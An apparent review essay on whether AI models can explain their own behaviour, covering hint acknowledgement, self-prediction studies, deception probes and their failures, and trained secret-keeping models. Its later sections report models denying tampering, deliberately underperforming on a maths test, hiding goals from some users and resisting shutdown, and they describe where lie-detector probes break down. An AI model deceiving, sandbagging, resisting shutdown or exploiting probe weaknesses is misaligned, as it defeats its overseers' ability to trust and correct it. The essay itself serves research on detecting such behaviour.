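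Someone who sees only a model's final answer will miss most of its acknowledgements of the hint. In a rougher keyword count, Young found words related to the hint in about 87.5% of the written reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression. I think that goes too far, because the prompt asked the models to select one option, and a short answer would normally leave out how the model arrived at it.

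A model is more likely to reveal an influence on its answer if it has to work through that influence in writing. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested this in eleven models by hiding the hinted answer behind a calculation or puzzle, such as a long multiplication. Some models needed written reasoning to decode some of the hints, but models tended to write out the decoding even when they could have done without it. The models were not told to conceal anything, so the result is only weak evidence about a model that is trying to hide its reasons.

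A story detail is a harder case than either kind of hint. The model can quote a hint from the prompt, and it has to write something down to solve a puzzle. The habit of giving old sailors old dogs isn't in the prompt and requires no written work. A 70% acknowledgement rate for hints is therefore no reason to expect 70% of explanations of story details to be right.

### Describing AI in general

A model that explains its choices correctly might still be relying on general knowledge of how AI models behave. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this by asking twelve models to predict their own behaviour. In one of the nine evaluations, they measured how often each model abandoned a correct answer in each school or university subject when the user pushed back. The model then predicted its rate for every subject. The score was the correlation r between predicted and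 measured rates, where 0 means the predictions don't track the differences between subjects and 1 means they track them perfectly.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown its measured behaviour in other situations | 0.19 |
| Another model, shown the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
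| The model, asked about "capable AI agents in general" with the same questions | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' predictions about themselves, with the same questions | 0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

More information helped, but asking a model about itself gave almost no advantage. The models' predictions correlated with their own behaviour at 0.27 and with other models' behaviour at 0.25. Newer and larger models were not detectably better, although the estimates were too uncertain to rule out a small improvement.

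If all models behaved alike, a general description would be as good as a personal one, and there would be no self-knowledge to find. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour was specific to it:

specific share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²

Here r_pool is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of the other models' rates, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise would allow. If r_pool were 0.6 and c were 0.9, the specific share would be 1 − (0.6/0.9)² ≈ 0.56. The actual shares ranged from about 0.04 for models' knowledge of different subjects to about 0.97 for tests of whether agents follow company policies. On the policy tests, the variation in a model's rates was almost all specific to that model, but its predictions still correlated only weakly with its behaviour.

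The one consistent effect of asking in the second person was that models described themselves as better behaved than a typical AI. On evaluations where a high rate is bad, predictions based on a description of the situation were 0.15 lower when the question was about the model than when it was about AI agents in general.

In one exception to the negative result, predictions made with the exact questions added a little information beyond the average behaviour of other models (partial correlation 0.12). Blandfort and Pawar point out that this could come from reading the questions well rather than from self-knowledge.

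The same comparison would be useful for fiction. If a model says that it tends to set stories in lighthouses, the investigator can ask it and a few other models where AI models in general tend to set stories. If they all answer "lighthouses", the first answer may be true without being evidence that the model has access to its own habits.

### What a missing picture would change

Vision-language models, which accept both text and images, allow an especially direct test because an experimenter can withhold one of the two inputs. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) gave ten such models one input and asked what they would answer if they also had the other. The researchers then supplied the missing input and compared the models' new answers with their predictions. In one of the four tasks, the models named a film's genres from its plot summary and poster.

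Restoring the missing input changed the answer more often than the models predicted in 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing input. In the other two, the answer never changed. In the film task, a median of 70.1% of answers changed, while the median predicted rate was no higher than 9.6% in any task. The wording of the prompts accounted for some of this gap. They included a remark that repeating the current answer was normal if the other input would add nothing, and removing it for two models raised the predicted rate for films from 10.3% to 32.0%. But across all the alternative wordings, the models still underestimated the rate of change in 52 of 64 cases.

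I doubt the low predictions are all mistakes. The models had to name the answer they would give, and the best single guess can be the current answer even when a change is likely. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of repeating its answer and a 5% chance of giving each of fourteen others. It should predict that it will repeat its answer, although it has a 70% chance of changing it.

Two other results avoid this problem. The models also had to say whether the input they had was enough to settle the question. They rarely said it wasn't, even when the missing input turned out to matter, but when they did, they were often right. In the second test, the models saw both inputs and named the answer that each would have supported alone. For films, they claimed in 48.8% of cases that only the text would have been enough to give the same answer. When Javadov and colleagues ran the models on each input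 separately, this was true in 25.5% of cases. The models claimed that neither input was enough alone in 14.3% of cases, but the actual figure was 38%. These are overall totals, so they don't show how often a model was right about a particular film.

If a model's explanation attributes the lighthouse in a picture-based story to the photograph, that is worth checking and easy to test. The investigator can generate the story again without the photograph and see whether the lighthouse still appears.

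### When models know more than an outsider

The best evidence for self-knowledge comes from comparisons in which two models receive the same training data about one of them. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked models hypothetical questions about short responses, such as what the second letter of the model's response would be if a prompt asked for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji. If the model actually answers "Togo", the correct prediction is "o". They trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, trained a second model on the same kind of examples of the first model's behaviour, and tested both on new tasks.

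Llama 70B predicted its own responses correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2% with more examples, so a shortage of examples does not explain why models were worse at predicting each other than themselves.

Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's responses, without giving it any new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour in 35.4% of cases and the old behaviour in 21.7%. It is very unlikely to have memorised the predictions that matched its new behaviour.

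The method has limits that matter for fiction. Without the special training, the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common response. Even with training, they struggled to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model predicts itself by working out its response internally and then extracting the requested property, which would be difficult for a long text. This process also wouldn't reveal why the model would give that response. Similarly, a shopper could correctly predict that she would pick the stockings on the right without knowing that she would pick them because of their position.

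Plunkett and colleagues tested reasons more directly by giving models preferences whose exact strength they knew. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chose between two options that differed in five ways. Macbeth, for instance, was shopping for a flat and cared about such things as its size and the height of its ceilings. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100, and chose the option with the higher score:

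score = ω₁a₁ + ω₂a₂ + ω₃a₃ + ω₄a₄ + ω₅a₅

Here ω is the weight of a feature and a is how much of that feature the option has. In a made-up example with two features, Macbeth's weights are 80 for natural light and −20 for size. A bright, small flat with values of 0.9 and 0.3 scores 72 − 6 = 66. A dim, large one with values of 0.4 and 1.0 scores 32 − 20 = 12, so Macbeth chooses the bright one.

The training data for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini contained 50 choices per character but not the weights behind them. In separate conversations, the models then reported how heavily they weighed each feature. These reports correlated with the weights implied by their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without this training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge about flats does not explain the result. The conversations contained no earlier choices from which the models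 could have inferred the weights.

Training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also improved reports about preferences that the experimenters had not instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. These figures are close to the best human result. Still, a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation in the weights. Plunkett and colleagues also caution that, in learning the preferences, the models may also have learned to give matching descriptions of themselves without inspecting how they decide.

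Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to predict whether an output would change if part of the prompt were removed. They added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and recorded Qwen3-8B's answers with and without it. A trained copy of Qwen3-8B then predicted whether the answer would change and what it would become. It was right about both in 83.4% of cases, compared with 58.1% for a Llama model with the same training and 8.9% for Qwen3-8B without the training. The untrained Qwen3-8B predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although about half of the answers changed.

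The trained copy also predicted the effects of altered activations better than Llama did, by 64.0% to 54.1%. The advantage may come more from having similar internals than from being the same model. The older Llama-3-8B did as well as a copy of Llama-3.1-8B at a related task, describing what the features of Llama-3.1-8B respond to. Li, Guo and colleagues also note that training changes the copy, so strictly speaking it explains the original model rather than itself.

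That change can be a serious problem if the goal is for a model to describe its present behaviour. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, the models' predictions improved but their behaviour shifted, so the predictions partly described how the models used to behave. The improvement also didn't carry over to other kinds of question. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that training can connect a model's report to something it computes while processing one prompt, but that no single run represents how often the model does something across many situations. This would reconcile their results with most of the positive ones. It would also fit the results on preference weights, if the model has to use those weights in every decision about flats.

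Trained explainers could be useful for quick predictions, such as whether the dog in a story would still limp if the daughter were an accountant. Nobody has shown that they work for this kind of detail, so an investigator would have to check a sample of their predictions against reruns. An ordinary model's explanation is better treated as a suggestion about which part of the prompt to change first.

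### An image model that describes its picture

Most image models can't answer questions about what they draw. *Draw and Tell* (Khan, Chen and Song, 2026) trained two of them, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.2 klein, to write a description while drawing. The description and the picture both begin as noise, and the network denoises them together. A single layer from a language model then turns the denoised description into words. At each step the description can use the prompt and the unfinished picture, but neither of them can use the description, so the picture is identical whether or not the model writes one.

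In this arrangement, no information flows from the description to the picture, so if the description mentions a red scarf, changing "red" to "blue" can't affect the scarf. Training on descriptions does affect the pictures indirectly, because the two tasks share most of the network. Pictures from the Stable Diffusion model trained with descriptions matched their prompts slightly better than those from a model trained on the same pictures without them (74.3% versus 73.4% on a standard test).

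The image model's descriptions cover what an image contains but not why. A vision-language model wrote the training examples, describing each image's objects, colours and positions. None of them explained why a scarf was red, so the image model had no chance to learn to explain that. Its descriptions draw on both the prompt and the picture, so a correct mention of the scarf doesn't show which one it came from.

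The content of the descriptions is also unreliable. The final layer had a perplexity of 13.5 when given the true encoded description of a picture, which is about equivalent to choosing among 13.5 equally likely words at each step. The perplexity rose to 46.3 with the description that Stable Diffusion generated. Most descriptions mentioned things that were in the picture, but some missed the main subject. Khan and colleagues call the descriptions readable but not yet faithful, and suggest that more accurate versions could help investigate a model's choices.

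They also tried letting the model use the description when generating the picture. When the model had not been trained to do this, its score fell from 74.3% to 54.8%. A version trained with access to the description scored 72.1% with that access and 73.1% without it. So the descriptions can affect a picture, at least for the worse, but a drop in the overall score doesn't show that the words "red scarf" make a scarf red.

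### Written plans

In other systems, a language model first writes a plan, a layout or a longer version of the prompt, and the image generator works from that text. A detail missing from the user's prompt may then have an obvious source. If the longer prompt mentions a red scarf, the image generator was following a request, but it remains unclear why the language model added the scarf.

A plan written before a picture doesn't necessarily control it. Khan and colleagues cite two earlier findings on this. In one system, part of the benefit of learning to plan remained when the model produced no plan for the picture, which suggests that training on plans can improve a generator even when it doesn't use one. In another, however, using a plan that was still wrong could make the result worse, which suggests that a plan can affect the picture. Neither finding shows whether a particular sentence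 in a plan determined a particular detail.

An investigator can test whether a model's stated plan controls its output by editing the plan and generating again with the same seed. Suppose the plan for a picture of a woman at a bus stop reads, "Put a dog on the left, so that she has something to look at." If changing "left" to "right" moves the dog across many seeds, and rewording the sentence without changing its meaning doesn't, the plan controls the dog's position. If the woman also turns her head to follow the dog, the plan controls more than the dog.

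The stated reason needs a separate test. Deleting "so that she has something to look at" might leave the picture unchanged, because the generator needs only the position. The reason could still have influenced the language model when it wrote the plan. But in this sentence the model wrote "left" before it wrote the reason, so the written reason can't have caused the dog's position, though an earlier representation of the same idea might have.

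A plan is easier to test when it gives the reason first, as in "She needs something to look at, so put a dog on the left." The investigator can change the opening to "She needs to look lonely" and let the language model finish the sentence many times. If the dog keeps appearing, the model probably had some other reason for including it, or none. Young recounts similar tests of written reasoning, in which Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. They found that the reasoning's influence on the answer varied considerably from task to task.

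## Telling a deliberate falsehood from a mistake

A model's explanation is least useful for judging whether it knowingly wrote something false, because the explanation could be false too. In an invented example, a model uses a laboratory report to write a sales page for a kettle. The report gives a boiling time of four minutes, but the model writes two. It may have misread the report, or it may have represented the right figure internally and written a more attractive one. Clearer formatting in the report might prevent a misreading, while a deliberate falsehood would be a reason to distrust the rest of the page.

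In *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), a model is lying rather than hallucinating if it knows the answer but gives a wrong one because of an instruction or some other incentive. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. They treat a model as believing something if the text before its answer clearly states it, if the model says it when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, or if the model had to learn it to do well in training. The first test assumes that the model read the text correctly, so the kettle page would count as a knowing falsehood even if the model had misread the report. An investigator would therefore also need to ask the model for the boiling time in a neutral setting.

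### How deception probes work

Deception probes predict whether a model is lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, describe a common recipe. The experimenter places the beginnings of factual statements after instructions to be honest or to be deceptive, and the probe learns weights w that separate the two sets of activations. The score of a new answer is an average over its T tokens:

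score = (1/T) Σ w · hₜ

Here hₜ stands for the activations at token t. The experimenter then sets a threshold that flags only 1% of the model's answers to ordinary requests. Cooney and colleagues also built a different probe by asking the model "Did you lie?" after its answer and training the probe on the activations at its yes or no.

A common measure of such probes is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. But the AUROC ignores the threshold above which an answer is flagged as a lie. If every lie in a test scored 0.6 and every honest answer scored 0.4, the AUROC would be 1, yet a threshold of 0.9 would catch none of the lies. Researchers therefore also report the share of lies caught at a fixed rate of false alarms, or the balanced accuracy.

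### From 96% to near chance

In early 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a linear probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the threshold from the scores of single tokens instead of the average score of each answer. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2%.

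Later that year, Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open models. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues report in *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) that standard probes had near-chance balanced accuracy on most of the benchmark's seven datasets. In the hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it has shown elsewhere that it knows. The benchmark's probe for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A similar probe at the model's middle layer ranked the answers well but caught none of the lies at the standard threshold.

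That dataset resembles the kettle case, because whether a reply is a lie depends on whether the model knows the answer. Al Zami and colleagues selected the Llama replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies and 112 were honest. To isolate a signal for knowledge, they put the same denials after 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, and took the difference between the average activations for the two sets. The resulting direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two models and narrowly in a third, but not in the fourth.

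The control for wording matters because 125 of Llama's 139 lies in the full dataset were denials of knowledge. Checking only whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916 without access to activations.

Probes can also respond to disobedience instead of falsehood. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a medieval physician. On Llama, most earlier probes could distinguish the characters' false answers from the ordinary assistant's true ones, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But the probes were relying on the instruction to play a character, which preceded only the false answers. When the researchers placed both kinds of answer after that instruction, the AUROC of a probe built with Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method fell from 0.86 to 0.44, and that of the "Did you lie?"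 probe from 0.90 to 0.33.

Another of their tests asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The answer "(13)" is correct but ignores the required format, while "[11]" uses the format but gives the wrong sum. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on such pairs, and the exception did badly on ordinary role-play. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe partly on examples in which the instructions required a wrong answer, and it scored about 0.98 on Llama's role-play answers with or without the shared instruction. Its perfect score on the bracket test is less impressive, since they designed the training data to separate wrong answers from disobedient ones. They expect probes still rely on other misleading cues.

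A detector's good overall score may also come mostly from catching lies that the experimenters requested. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.98 for a detector on Llama-3.3-70B. Only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive answers in the test were spontaneous, and the detector barely distinguished those from truthful answers.

Different kinds of deception may need different probes. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), choosing the best single probe raised the AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind of deception in hindsight raised it by 0.108. Detecting deception in a model's activations is also different from controlling it by changing them, and *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that one can succeed without the other.

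### The labelling problem

Testing a deception detector requires falsehoods known to be deliberate. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't have enough of them. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, and give three reasons why apparent examples may not qualify.

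A model may give false answers out of habit. A dog may whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner believes. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have learned only to respond to the name that way. Its answers would then be closer to a default, like image models' tendency to draw clocks at 10:10, than to an attempt to mislead Alice.

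A model may also state a falsehood because it is playing a role, and an author who writes a lying character isn't trying to deceive the reader. In one honesty test, the model plays a secret service agent who has a reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with lines of dialogue and descriptions of its own posture, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like those in the test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

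The prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini stop claiming this. Gemini may have been sincere in that conversation when it said it was Qwen.

A falsehood can be deliberate without being deceptive. In another test, a user says that the right answer to a question about viruses will help build a bioweapon, and demands a single-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, followed by an explanation that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan.

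Researchers can avoid the question of intent by looking for statements that a model knows are false, but they still have to establish what the model believes, and it is unclear whether fiction should count as false. They can instead label a statement as a lie only when the model's written reasoning reveals the deception. The labels are then clear, but a detector that passes such a test may work only on deception that the model writes down. Von Klinski and colleagues define lies relative to what the ordinary assistant believes. This makes it clear how to label role-play, but it also counts a model as lying when it plays a medieval physician as instructed.

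### Models trained to keep a secret

Researchers can also train a secret into a model, like the hidden motive of the Haiku model in the chocolate audit. Cooney and colleagues made 13 such models with seven kinds of secret. Models with one of these secrets "know" that the user is female but deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, they use the feminine form *allée*. On new tasks like this, the better of the two base models acted on the gender it had learned in 78% of cases. This is some evidence that the model had a belief as well as a trained denial.

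Detectors that worked on instructed lies did much worse on these models. The table shows median balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | Instructed lies | Trained secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier based on replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained secrets. It had an advantage, because Cooney and colleagues kept only the lies where the reasoning revealed the secret. They also acknowledge that, more generally, these tests can include only lies that some method can already detect, because proving that a model holds a secret belief is itself a form of lie detection.

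Hollinsworth and colleagues got better results on seven of these models and one of their own. They trained larger probes on about 153,000 transcripts, mostly artificial ones in which a statement contradicts something earlier in the text. They tested how well the probes distinguished a model's false denials of its own hidden goal from true denials of goals it didn't have. The best AUROC was 0.997, and the median for their largest type of probe was 0.908.

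A simpler method worked equally well. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the models "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities of an admission and a denial. This gave a median of 0.913, so an investigator may not need a probe if the model's token probabilities are available.

The probe's AUROC was only 0.63 on a model that secretly underperforms at maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not have believed it had the goal, and the AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. Their explanation is plausible, and they used activation oracles to check it. But if researchers took every missed lie as a sign that the model lacked the belief, no result could count against the probe.

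The eighth model promotes a fictional cloud provider to enterprise customers but behaves normally with free users. With the threshold set to give 2% false alarms, the probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to enterprise customers and 2% of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may "believe" it has no hidden goal when it is in its role with free users.

### How often a flag is right

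Even an accurate test produces many false accusations when deliberate falsehoods are rare. Suppose that 5% of a model's false statements are deliberate, and that a test catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of honest mistakes. Out of 1,000 false statements, it would flag:

Deliberate falsehoods: 50 × 0.90 = 45

Honest mistakes: 950 × 0.05 = 47.5

Only 45 of the 92.5 flags, or about 49%, would be right. If the test flagged 1% of mistakes instead, it would produce 9.5 false flags, and about 83% of all flags would be right.

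These rates are invented. The real false-alarm rate for mistakes is hard to infer from the studies above because their thresholds come mostly from ordinary or honest answers, and a probe might react differently to a sincere error.

A stricter threshold can make a probe's flags less reliable. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects false claims by AI agents. The probe caught 56.8% of deceptive runs at a 2% false-alarm rate, but only 18.9% at a 1% rate. If the same rates applied to the 1,000 false statements, about 60% of flags would be right at the looser threshold and 50% at the stricter one, because the stricter threshold halves the false alarms but removes two-thirds of the correct flags. The probe also used activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed a Gemini agent's transcripts, so the activations can't directly show what Gemini believed.

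The same arithmetic applies to a single detail in a story, and it is easiest to do with odds:

odds after the test = odds before × (catch rate / false-alarm rate)

Suppose a test catches 90% of planned details and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. A positive result then multiplies the odds that a detail was planned by 18. If an investigator tests all 200 details in a story, of which ten are planned, the odds for any one detail start at 1 to 19. A positive result raises them to 18 to 19, so a flagged flowerpot is about as likely to be filler as part of a plan. If the investigator tests only the flowerpot, because a key turns up under it later, the odds might start at even, and a positive result would make it about 95% likely that the flowerpot was planned.

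A second positive test can multiply the odds again, but the full increase applies only if its errors are independent of the first test's. Two probes on the same activations could easily make the same mistake, which is less likely with a probe and an experiment that changes the prompt.

### Separating a motive from a misunderstanding

To investigate the kettle page, one could change the incentive and see whether the error changes with it. If the model also writes "two minutes" in a neutral data sheet, it probably misread the report. If the error appears only on sales pages, a motive becomes more likely. One could also make a slow boil the selling point. A model that distorts figures to sell kettles should then give a longer time, while one that misread the report should still write "two minutes".

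*Model Incrimination* points out that a worrying action can come from confusion, so the action alone doesn't establish bad intent. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson investigated a case in which DeepSeek R1 had to take a simple maths test. A file contained a note, supposedly from an earlier copy of R1, saying that it had made the questions too easy so that the test couldn't accurately assess models for use in autonomous weapons. When asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious about the test materials or set-up, R1 said no in 46.9% of runs.

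R1 might not have realised that the question covered the note. To test this, Aditya and Gerson changed the note to say that the earlier copy had tampered with the test for fun. With the new note, R1 concealed the tampering in only 1 of 86 runs, so it evidently understood the question.

The researchers next kept the concern about weapons but attributed the tampering to a whistleblowing developer. The rate of false denials fell from 46.9% to 7.4%, so concern about weapons can't be the whole explanation. In the original version, R1's reasoning often included statements that it should be consistent with its earlier copy. When the researchers repeatedly resampled to remove sentences about that copy, the rate in that version fell to 33.0%. Doubts about the note appeared at similar rates in both versions (12.2% and 16.6%), so greater trust in its own copy doesn't seem to explain the difference.

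Aditya and Gerson conclude that R1 was trying to be consistent with its earlier self. However, the note ended with "I hope you understand why I did this," and removing that line made denials much less common. R1 may partly have read the note as a request to keep quiet, which would make some of its behaviour closer to following an instruction.

In another of their experiments, the same method pointed to a misunderstanding as the cause of behaviour that looked like self-preservation. R1 deliberately did badly on a maths test in 60.5% of runs after reading that a score above 50% would lead to "unlearning" instead of deployment. Its reasoning showed confusion about whether the user wanted a low score. Edits that clarified the user's wishes but left the threat in place reduced the rate to 4.2%.

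Clarifying the instructions can also hide a motive. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted a shutdown that would interrupt its task. Once the prompt said that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model complied in all 1,000 runs. One commenter objected that the model might still see avoiding shutdown as useful for its goals but give more weight to the explicit instruction. Another replied that following instructions and wanting to finish the current task were enough to explain the results. The experiment doesn't rule out that the model had a weaker motive to avoid shutdown, which the clearer instruction overrode.
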